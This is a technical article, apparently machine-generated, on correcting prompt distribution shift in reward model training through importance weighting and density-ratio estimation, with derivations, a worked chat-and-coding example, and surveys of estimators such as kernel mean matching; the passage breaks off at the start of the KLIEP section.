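# Importance weighting and density-ratio correction for prompt shift in reward model training

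## Reward models and the prompts they are trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y), which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants train this network on human judgements and then use its scores in place of human judges, because paying people to read every answer an assistant produces during training would cost far too much. But the judgements cover answers to one collection of prompts, and users send others. Importance weighting is an old statistical method for correcting this mismatch. It weights each training example in proportion to how much more common its prompt is in use than in the collected data. That proportion is a ratio of two probability densities, and methods that estimate and apply it are called density-ratio correction.

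### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI collected human preferences between short summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the team gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model, its starting version, the original poster and various baselines. They then showed hired labelers two summaries at a time and asked which was better. Each judgment produced a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (here, the post), two responses (the summaries) and a label saying which response won. The team released 64,832 of these pairs. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model that matches human labels on three pairs out of four may therefore already be close to the rate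 at which people agree with each other.

To get from pairs to scores, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole on the labels. The training objective rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

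P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two units, and 2.13 when it trails by two, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves it unchanged, so preference pairs cannot determine whether a good poem should score higher than a good tax explanation.

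Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. If 30% of the pairs have coding prompts, those pairs supply 30% of the terms in the average, regardless of how many users ask for code.

The finished reward model has several uses. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer by reinforcement learning to produce text with a high value of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

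where π is the summarizer in training, π₀ is the version it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the outputs from straying too far from those that the reward model saw in its own training. It acts on responses given a prompt, however, and offers no protection if the prompts themselves are unfamiliar.

A simpler use is best-of-n selection, in which the assistant writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested their reward models this way with four candidates per prompt. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, combined this selection with training. The assistant writes eight responses to a prompt, then trains on the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest, as though a person had labelled the pair.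 Their reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, while the prompts for the later rounds came from a different set. So a mismatch in prompts can arise within the training pipeline, before deployment.

### Collected prompts and the prompts users send

The collection distribution p(x) is the distribution of prompts in the preference data, and the deployment distribution q(x) is the distribution of prompts on which the reward model, or the assistant trained with it, is used.

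*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes its prompt distribution, p(x), in detail. Its builders took the prompts for the Code and Multilingual subsets from ShareGPT, which has about 90,000 prompts and ends in April 2023, and those for the General and STEM subsets from WildChat-1M, which has a million and ends in April 2024. They stratified the ShareGPT prompts by language and the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity. They chose WildChat partly to avoid overlap with the prompts in their previous dataset. These choices are sensible, but none was meant to reproduce the mix of requests that an assistant receives.

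*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published description of q(x). According to a Harvard note on the study, it applied automatic classifiers to about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and no researcher saw the content of a message. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations. A United Nations University digest, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives their shares as 29%, 24% and 24%, with computer programming at 4.2%. A preference dataset that has a whole subset for code, and recruits annotators with software engineering experience to label it, gives programming more prominence than it has in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

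This doesn't make the dataset wrong, since builders often over-sample difficult or valuable requests on purpose, and a company that sells a programming tool has a q(x) made up almost entirely of code requests. But p(x) reflects the choices of whoever built the dataset, while q(x) depends on the product and the date. According to UNU, information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use and writing shrank from 36% to 24%, so a dataset that matched its users perfectly at the outset would have stopped matching them even if nobody changed it.

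Comparing prompts by broad topic also understates how much they shift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied WildChat, a set of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI models. They kept only the English prompts, grouped them by time, type of user and place, and compared the groups with MAUVE, which estimates how much two collections of text overlap in an embedding space. Scores range from near 0 for almost no overlap to near 1 for nearly identical collections. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05.

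They then fine-tuned assistants on one group's prompts and compared them with assistants fine-tuned on prompts from the group under test, using GPT-4o as the judge. The mismatched assistants lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. With no ties, two equally good assistants would each lose half, so a 73% loss rate does not mean a 73% drop in quality. The experiment also tested assistants that learn to imitate answers, not reward models, which rank them. It does show that natural prompt shift is large and that it harms at least one kind of model trained on prompts.

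### Which part of the data changes

The probability of drawing a particular preference pair, with responses y₁ and y₂ and label ℓ, splits into three factors:

p(x, y₁, y₂, ℓ) = p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂).

Someone supplies a prompt x, some process produces two responses y₁ and y₂, and a judge picks a winner, recorded as ℓ. Prompt shift changes only p(x). Response shift changes p(y₁, y₂ | x), as happens when a newer model writes the responses or when reinforcement learning has altered the assistant's style. A change of preferences alters p(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂), as happens when there are new annotators or new guidelines, or when users have come to want something else.

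Prompt shift also changes the overall distribution of responses, because more requests for code, for example, lead to more responses containing code. This is still prompt shift as long as the distribution of responses to any given prompt stays the same.

Covariate shift is the statistical term for a change in the distribution of the inputs while the label, given the input, keeps its distribution. For a reward model the input is the prompt together with both responses, so prompt shift and response shift both qualify, and a change of preferences does not. The correct weight for a pair under covariate shift is the ratio of the new input probability to the old one,

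q(x) q(y₁, y₂ | x) / [p(x) p(y₁, y₂ | x)],

and if the process that produces responses has not changed, the response terms cancel and leave the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Weighting by prompts alone therefore assumes that old pairs contain the sort of responses that the reward model will have to judge. When a dataset's responses come from models a generation or two older than the deployed assistant, the assumption is false to some degree, and weights on the prompts will not repair it.

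The requirement that labels keep their distribution is also easier to break than it looks. Suppose that nurses and parents type the same question about a drug dose, and that nurses prefer the terse answer while parents prefer the longer one. If the dataset came mostly from nurses and the traffic comes mostly from parents, the same prompt with the same two responses will usually get a different label, because the prompt doesn't record who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) starts from this sort of disagreement, in which users want different answers to the same task. A change of users is prompt shift if the prompt states what the user wants. Otherwise it changes the label factor, which w(x) cannot correct.

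### What a change of prompts costs

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, so the test estimates accuracy under p(x), not q(x). Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that such fixed test sets cover too little. They instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and send those cases to a judge. This finds failures efficiently and ranks the models, but it can't give average accuracy in deployment because it deliberately picks contentious cases.

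Le and colleagues provide the most recent systematic comparison across preference datasets. Their main subject is weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, but they also trained the larger model directly on each dataset's original labels. For Llama-3.1-8B and three datasets about helpfulness, the accuracies in percent were:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
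|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76 | 72.64 | 71.47 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26 | 64.67 | 77.31 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.66 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. This is a fairer measure of the transfer loss than the 18-point drop between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful in the top row, because Anthropic Helpful is a harder test, on which even the model trained on it gets only 72.64%. The 11.66-point gap may still overstate the loss somewhat, since Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs. Le and colleagues report an average gap of 5.22 points over all their transfers, which cover two model families and include harmlessness datasets. The six helpfulness transfers in the table average about 8 points, so the harmlessness datasets evidently transfer to each other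 with smaller losses. Replacing the original labels with a small model's labels widened the average gap by 0.23 to 2.83 points, depending on the training method, so most of the loss comes from moving between datasets.

The 5.22-point loss from using one dataset's reward model on another should not be attributed to prompt shift alone, because the datasets also differ in their responses and labels. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and Anthropic Helpful prompts 162, which is a clear prompt shift. But the preferred responses also differ in length, averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's dataset has simple human choices, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from multiple annotators, and UltraFeedback has ratings by GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, responses and labels vary together, and their design cannot separate the effects.

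An older experiment tested changes to prompts and responses separately. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a public reward model and the English summarization comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, keeping the original labels. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals. It fell about 2 points, to 70.29%, when only the prompts were translated, and more than 6 points, to 65.69%, when only the responses were translated. With both translated, it was 64.44%. A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites the 2-point drop as evidence on what it calls question shift.

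The drop may be so small because the reward model understands French posts nearly as well as English ones, which is plausible for a network with multilingual pretraining, and LeVine and colleagues suggest something similar. Or the model may not depend much on the post, because a fluent and specific summary tends to beat a clumsy one whatever the post said. Another of their tests favours the second explanation. They replaced, inserted and deleted words in the prompts at random, at increasing rates, and found that accuracy fell less than they had expected even when the prompts were completely random. A model that can pick many of the preferred summaries without a meaningful prompt will also lose little accuracy when the prompt is translated, so its robustness to translation is not very reassuring.

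Lin and colleagues came closer to a natural prompt shift with the labels held steady. They trained reward models on the Reddit part of the summarization data and tested them on summaries of CNN and DailyMail news articles, which the same labelers had judged. They compared an explicit reward model with the implicit one that an assistant acquires through direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate scorer. The explicit model held up better on the news articles. When they trained and tested on different datasets, so that both prompts and responses changed, explicit reward models lost between 3.4 and 14.2 points, depending on the model and the training set. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback went from 82.5% on that dataset to an average of 69.0% on the others. Some of that 13.5-point difference will again come from harder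 test sets.

A shift in prompts doesn't always hurt a reward model. The 2025 survey also reports work in which reward models for step-by-step reasoning, trained only on easy problems, helped choose among answers to harder ones, with gains of 8–10% over majority voting. The skill clearly carried over, though models trained on the hard problems might have done better still.

Zhou and Li test how prompts affect a reward model's judgments by holding the responses fixed and varying only the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four responses in distinct styles and wrote four versions of the prompt, each of which makes a different response the right choice. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", the terse, formal response is right when the user wants a precise legal definition, and the chatty one is right when the user wants something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop.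 A scorer that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best of four responses 25% of the time, because each response is right under its own prompt and wrong under the others. Among 24 reward models, the best reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on the best-of-four choice.

These prompts are synthetic, and the test doesn't move from one population of users to another, so it doesn't measure the harm from prompt shift either. But it does give a reason to distrust the 2-point figure. Current reward models make many mistakes when the right answer depends on the prompt, and a dataset of summaries with translated posts would have hidden most of them. A reward model that makes little use of the prompt has to apply roughly the same preferences to responses for every prompt, and the mix of prompts in p(x) determines whose preferences those are.

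## The weighted loss and when it changes the result

Importance weighting lets a developer who can't change the prompts in a preference dataset change how much each one counts. It multiplies the loss on each pair by the density ratio of its prompt and leaves the responses and labels unchanged. Under a few conditions, the average weighted loss over the collected data estimates the average loss in deployment. Weighting doesn't always produce a different reward model, because a model that can fit every kind of prompt at once reaches the same solution under any mix of prompts.

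### From the collection average to the deployment average

The quantity worth minimizing is E_q[loss], the average Bradley–Terry loss over the pairs that deployment would produce. The data come from the collection distribution, so they only provide averages of the form E_p. To get from one to the other, write the deployment average as a sum over all prompts, response pairs and labels, with the probability split into its three factors:

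E_q[loss] = Σ q(x) · q(y₁, y₂ | x) · q(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂) · loss

Then multiply and divide each term by the probability of the same pair in the collected data:

= Σ p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂) · [q(x)/p(x)] · [q(y₁, y₂ | x)/p(y₁, y₂ | x)] · [q(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂)/p(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂)] · loss

Under pure prompt shift, the response and label factors are the same in collection and deployment, so the last two ratios equal 1:

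= Σ p(x) · p(y₁, y₂ | x) · p(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss

What remains is an average over the collection distribution:

= E_p[w(x) · loss].

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, go through the same steps for supervised learning in general. With n collected pairs, training minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · lossᵢ,

and for any fixed setting of the network's parameters the expected value of this sum is the deployment loss. If coding prompts make up 10% of the data and 60% of the traffic, each coding pair gets a weight of 6. If chat prompts go from 90% to 40%, each chat pair gets 0.44. The weights average 1 over the collected data, so the overall scale of the loss stays put.

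Since w depends only on x, all the pairs on one prompt share one weight, whatever the responses were and whichever won. Deployment enters the formula only through q(x), so a developer needs a sample of the prompts that users send, and nobody has to answer those prompts or judge the answers. This is most of the method's appeal, given what human comparisons cost. (The ratio itself still has to come from somewhere, usually from comparing the two sets of prompts.)

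The same algebra works for any quantity computed from a pair, including accuracy, so weighted accuracy on held-out pairs from the old dataset estimates accuracy in deployment. Kimura and Hino explain that ordinary cross-validation gives a biased estimate of the error under covariate shift, and that weighting removes nearly all of the bias. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various weighted estimates were consistently below the true error, so the theoretical guarantee may be somewhat optimistic in practice.

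### Conditions for the identity

The derivation divides by p(x), so any prompt that users can send must have some chance of appearing in the collected data. In statistical terms, the support of q must lie within the support of p.

How demanding this is becomes clearer from a case where it comes for free. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the identity to the opposite shift. They keep the prompts fixed, and the responses change because reinforcement learning changes the assistant. The prompt and label factors cancel, which leaves a ratio for each response:

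w = [π_new(y₁ | x) · π_new(y₂ | x)] / [π_old(y₁ | x) · π_old(y₂ | x)].

A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so the support condition holds automatically for responses. The probability of any text can also be computed under both models, so the weight can be calculated directly. Prompt weights can't be calculated this way because people write the prompts and nobody has a formula for their probabilities. The support condition can also fail for prompts. For example, a dataset gathered only in English contains no Thai prompts to weight up.

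The derivation also assumes that the process generating the responses stays the same. If it has changed, the two mismatches compound. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the average error of a learned reward in deployment by the root-mean-square error on the collection distribution times a coefficient. That coefficient is at most a prompt factor multiplied by a response factor. The prompt factor is √E_p[w(x)²], which is 1.94 for the shift from 90% chat to 40% chat. If the response factor were 3, the bound would allow nearly six times the collection error, though real errors may be far lower.

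Finally, judges must label a given pair as they did before. Moving between datasets like those Le and colleagues compared breaks both this condition and the previous one. Weighting by w(x) alone would then estimate the loss on new prompts with the old responses and the old judges, a combination that won't occur in deployment.

### A worked example with chat and coding users

Suppose a reward model scores two responses based only on which is longer. Its single parameter θ is the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. Chat users prefer the longer response with logit +1, or σ(1) ≈ 73% of the time. Coding users prefer it with logit −1, or 27% of the time. The collected prompts are 90% chat and 10% coding, and the deployment prompts are 40% chat and 60% coding.

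In the collected data, the longer response wins 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 68.5% of the comparisons. The model has only one parameter, so the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when σ(θ) equals this share, and unweighted training gives θ = log(0.685/0.315) ≈ 0.78. Weighted training multiplies the chat terms by 0.44 and the coding terms by 6, which lowers the longer response's share of wins to 45.4%, the same as in deployment. This gives θ = log(0.454/0.546) ≈ −0.19.

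The table compares both with a model that has a separate θ for each type of prompt. Agreement is the expected share of comparisons in which the model scores the user's preferred response higher.

| Model | θ | Agreement, chat | Agreement, coding | Agreement, deployment | Loss, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.78 | 73% | 27% | 45% | 0.80 |
| Weighted | −0.19 | 27% | 73% | 55% | 0.69 |
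| Separate θ per type | +1 and −1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.58 |

The unweighted model does worse in deployment than a model that gives every response the same score, whose loss would be 0.693. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal this, since the model agrees with users 68% of the time on pairs from the old dataset. Weighting the same held-out pairs would give the correct figure of 45%.

Weighting helps, but less than the ten-point gain in agreement might suggest. The weighted loss is 0.689, barely below the loss from equal scores. Weighting also makes only chat users worse off, lowering their agreement with the model from 73% to 27%. The single parameter has to favour the same length for everyone, so the weights only determine which group's preference the model follows. Neither model would appeal much to a developer concerned with the worst-served group rather than the average user.

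The separate θ values add another 18 points by letting the score depend on the type of prompt. Weighting has no effect on this larger model. All pairs of the same type have the same weight, so weighting multiplies the chat part of the loss by 0.44 and the coding part by 6. Each part has its own θ, so multiplying it by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

### Well-specified and misspecified models

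Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that the best weights, given a lot of data, depend on whether the model class is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities of the labels. If it is, uniform weights are best, so ordinary training is optimal. If no setting does this, the model class is misspecified and the best weight is the density ratio.

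Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for the well-specified case. Take one prompt and one pair of responses, and let s* be the true probability that y₁ wins and s the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected loss is

−s* log s − (1 − s*) log(1 − s) = H(s*) + KL(s* ‖ s).

The term H(s*) reflects how much people disagree about this pair, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(s* ‖ s) is zero when s = s* and positive otherwise. If one setting of the parameters gives s = s* everywhere, it minimizes the loss on each prompt, and so minimizes every weighted average of those losses. Training on p and training on q then lead to the same model.

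When no such setting exists, lowering the loss on some prompts raises it on others, and the best compromise depends on the distribution of prompts. Unweighted training converges to the best compromise for p. More data doesn't help. Even with a million pairs, the unweighted θ in the example would still be 0.78.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates misspecification with a linear model of a quadratic relationship. The best straight line through a curve depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) reports a simulation with the same pattern, in which the training inputs were centred on 0.8 and the test inputs on 0. Over 200 repetitions, a cubic model, which could express the true relationship, did as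 well without weights as with them, while weighting helped a quadratic model, which could not.

Weighting increases the standard error even when the model is correct without it. If both groups in the example instead preferred the longer response with logit +1, the one-parameter model would be correct. With 1,000 collected pairs, the standard error of the estimate of θ would be about 0.07 without weights and about 0.14 with them. The weighted estimate is less precise because 100 coding pairs receive 60% of the total weight, so the dataset provides only as much information as about 265 equally weighted pairs.

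Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Shimodaira makes the same point about moderate sample sizes and proposes choosing the weights by a criterion that estimates the expected loss. Suppose that coding users prefer the longer response with logit +0.8 and chat users with +1. The unweighted θ converges to 0.98, but the best value for deployment is 0.88. The model is only slightly misspecified, and with fewer than about 1,300 pairs the unweighted estimate will typically be closer to 0.88 than the weighted one, because its smaller variance makes up for its bias.

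Shimodaira's result left open whether some cleverer method, not based on weights, could beat ordinary training in the well-specified case. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that none can, beyond a constant factor. For a model with d parameters and n training examples, they showed that the excess loss in deployment is, up to constants and logarithms,

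Tr(I_q · I_p⁻¹) / n.

Here I_p is the Fisher information of the collected data, a matrix that describes how precisely those data determine each combination of parameters. I_q is the same matrix for deployment and describes how much an error in each combination would raise the loss. Prompt shift therefore greatly raises the deployment loss when deployment depends on parameters that the collected data barely constrain.

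One of Ge and colleagues' applications is to logistic regression, which is close to reward modelling because a Bradley–Terry model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. The training inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, and the deployment inputs lie on the same sphere shifted a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the labels. The excess loss grows as (d + r²)/n, so the shift adds little loss until r exceeds √d. The two spheres hardly intersect, so the density ratio doesn't exist and importance weighting is impossible. Ordinary training still works because a model with the correct formula extrapolates to inputs it wasn't fitted on.

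Their guarantee for weighted training, by contrast, requires a finite upper limit on w, and when the model is well-specified, the resulting bound is never smaller than the unweighted one. They also proved that in some misspecified cases, unweighted training converges to the wrong answer and weighted training to the right one. In some of these cases, no method can beat weighting by more than a constant factor, though the proof relies on specially constructed distributions and model classes.

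### Which case a large reward model is in

Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. The chat-and-coding example seems to support this, since any large language model can distinguish a coding request from small talk and could learn a different length preference for each. But their theorems assume a loss with a single minimum and a sample size that grows as a power of the number of parameters (the fourth power for logistic regression, which they concede may be more than necessary). A reward model with billions of parameters and perhaps a hundred thousand preference pairs is far from meeting those conditions, so the theorems can't settle the question for reward models.

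Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity brings a model closer to the well-specified case, but they show that very flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance when the model class contains only smooth functions and the true function has jumps. They studied kernel ridge regression, whose flexibility depends on the choice of kernel, and proved that in such cases the fit converges to a different approximation for each choice of weights. Ackermann and colleagues simply state that the true human reward is generally outside what a reward model can represent.

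The Bradley–Terry formula is another reason the model may be misspecified. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three equally large groups of people whose combined preferences among three responses form a cycle. The second response beats the first two-thirds of the time, the first beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the second. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, however large the network that computes them. The fitted scores then depend on which responses the judges compared most often.

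This is a good reason to weight responses, but it doesn't justify weighting prompts. If a network could fit its scores for each prompt independently, it would reach the best available compromise on every prompt, and changing the mix of prompts wouldn't change those compromises. Prompt weights matter only to the extent that fitting one kind of prompt interferes with fitting another.

The amount of interference in a large reward model is an empirical question, and it depends on more than the model's capacity. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, considered the objection that a complex enough model makes importance weighting unnecessary. They replied that very complex models have very high variance, so in practice people have to limit complexity, and that cross-validation, the usual way to choose the limit, itself needs weights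 under covariate shift. Reward models also have finite training data. When coding prompts are scarce, a network may extend chat users' preferences to them even though it has the capacity to treat them differently. Current reward models do poorly on Zhou and Li's test, where the right answer depends on the prompt, which suggests that this sort of spillover is common.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that weights can change what a neural reward model learns. The researchers fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on 155,577 human preference pairs from Arena, a platform that collects users' comparisons of AI responses. They then adjusted each training pair's weight to reduce the loss on 6,796 labelled pairs about science, mathematics and coding. On a separate test set of the same kind, the weighted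 model's loss was 0.578, about 15% lower than with uniform weights.

If the network had been well-specified and had ample data, weights based on prompts alone would have changed almost nothing. But Driss and colleagues did not use density ratios. Their weights could also depend on the answers and labels, so some of the gain may come from giving less weight to careless or malicious judgements. The target labels also came from qualified annotators or automatic checks, while the training labels came from ordinary users. The reward model was small, at half a billion parameters, and a larger one might gain less. The experiment is strong evidence that weights can matter for neural reward models, but it does not show that w(x) would have produced the same improvement.

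A large reward model is probably close to well-specified for common, easily recognized kinds of prompts, because it has plenty of data on them and can learn the preferences for each kind separately. Weighting can help most on prompts that are rare in the collected data and common in deployment. But these prompts also have the largest weights and the fewest pairs to average over.

### Scores that weights cannot compare

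Adding any amount c(x) to every score on a prompt x doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, whether or not the loss is weighted by w(x). Even perfectly accurate weights therefore leave this part of the reward undetermined.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this also holds for rankings of any number of responses to one prompt. It also shows that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal assistant in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Best-of-n selection doesn't depend on c(x) either, since all the candidates answer the same prompt.

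The constant matters whenever someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response below a fixed threshold. It also affects averages, so if the mean reward rises after traffic shifts from chat to coding, the assistant may have improved, or coding prompts may just have larger constants.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this can affect data selection. They pooled responses to 378 prompts, with each response rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. With six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of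 the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores therefore carried some useful information about differences between prompts, even in the models trained only on preference pairs, whose loss did not require it.

Getting this information reliably requires a different kind of label. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with 1.7 billion parameters, some of which were also trained to match the average human rating of the responses to each prompt. The models without this target ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts were rated 0.118 points lower. In a separate comparison on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, the models trained to match average ratings beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training by 0.180 points.

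## Estimating the density ratio from two sets of prompts

A developer has to estimate the weights w(x) = q(x)/p(x) from n_p prompts in the preference dataset and n_q prompts from deployment logs. Several statistical methods can do this. They differ mainly in how they measure the error of an estimated ratio, and all of them become unreliable when the two sets of prompts have little in common.

### Why dividing two density estimates works badly

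The obvious method is to estimate p(x) from the collected prompts and q(x) from the deployment prompts, then divide q(x) by p(x). Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, objected that a small error in p(x) can produce a very large weight. Suppose a prompt has p(x) = 0.001 and q(x) = 0.002, so its weight should be 2. If p(x) is estimated as 0.0001, the weight becomes 20. These errors are most harmful for prompts that are rare in the collected data, whose density is also the hardest to estimate.

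Estimating two whole distributions is also more work than the task requires. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues simulated two Gaussian distributions in up to 20 dimensions, with centres one unit apart along the first dimension. The true ratio is e^(x₁ − 1/2), which depends only on the first coordinate. Separate density estimates still have to model every coordinate, and their error rose sharply with the number of dimensions. Methods that estimated the ratio directly had smaller errors when well tuned. Much of what makes up a prompt, such as ordinary grammar, is likewise common to both sets and cancels in the ratio.

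Language models assign probabilities to text, so a developer could fine-tune one model on each set of prompts and subtract their log-probabilities to estimate the log ratio. But small errors add up over a long prompt. If the difference between the two models' log-probabilities is off by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, the log ratio for a HelpSteer3 prompt of average length (565 tokens) is off by 5.65 and the weight by a factor of about 284.

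### Counting categories

The simplest workable estimator is post-stratification, which survey researchers use to correct samples that contain too many of one kind of respondent. The developer sorts both sets of prompts into the same categories and computes, for each category k,

w_k = (share of deployment prompts in k) / (share of collected prompts in k).

Every prompt in the category gets this weight. The weights of 0.44 and 6 in the earlier chat-and-coding example came from this formula.

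The method assumes that the two sets differ only in how common each category is. If the collected coding prompts are mostly homework exercises but users mostly ask for help with large existing programs, giving coding prompts a weight of 6 mainly increases the influence of homework exercises. Finer categories reduce this error but leave fewer prompts in each. When 10 of 1,000 collected prompts fall in a category, chance alone typically moves its share, and therefore its weight, by about a third. If no collected prompts fall in a category, its weight can't be calculated. The next section covers how to choose the categories.

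The other estimators use similarity between prompts instead of categories. They usually compute it from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent text. If the features recorded only whether a prompt was chat or coding, each of these estimators would, without regularization, give the same average weights as counting. Their advantage is that they can share information between similar prompts in different categories.

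### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced, looks for weights that make the collected prompts resemble the deployment prompts on average. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two prompts are. A common choice is a Gaussian function of the distance between embeddings, whose width σ determines how close two prompts must be to count as similar. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features Φ(x), which may be infinitely long. The method chooses the weights wᵢ to minimize

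‖ (1/n_p) Σᵢ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_q) Σⱼ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²,

where the xᵢ are collected prompts and the x′ⱼ are deployment prompts. Multiplying out the square removes Φ and leaves a problem that standard software can solve:

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ κᵢ wᵢ, where κᵢ = (n_p/n_q) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

Each weight must lie between 0 and a limit B, and the average weight must be within a tolerance ε of 1. κᵢ is large when many deployment prompts resemble the collected prompt xᵢ, which raises the weight of xᵢ. The double sum grows when similar collected prompts all have large weights, so the weight is divided among near-duplicates.

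With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, and unlimited data, the solution is exactly q(x)/p(x). For finite samples, Huang and colleagues proved that even the true weights only bring the two averages within a constant times √(B²/n_p + 1/n_q) of each other, where B is the largest ratio. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is encouraging for text, but it grows with B. With B = 100, a dataset of 10,000 collected prompts adds as much to the bound as a deployment sample of one prompt.

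The method gives weights for the collected prompts but no formula for weighting a new one. A developer therefore can't check the estimate on held-out prompts, which makes the kernel width hard to choose. According to *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009), people often set the width to the median distance between samples, without much justification. If the width is far too small, every prompt resembles only itself and the weights come out nearly equal. The double sum also requires the similarity of every pair of collected prompts, which is ten billion numbers for 100,000 prompts.

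In Huang and colleagues' own 23 benchmark comparisons, kernel mean matching always had lower error than unweighted training, and it was the most accurate method tested in 13 of them. It sometimes beat weights computed from the true sampling probabilities, perhaps because estimated weights also correct for chance differences between the two samples. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) found the largest and most consistent gains when the fitted model was too simple for the data, which agrees with Shimodaira's result that weights matter for misspecified models.

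### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, produces a function that can assign a weight to any prompt. Sugiyama and colleagues write the estimated ratio as

ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l φ_l(x),

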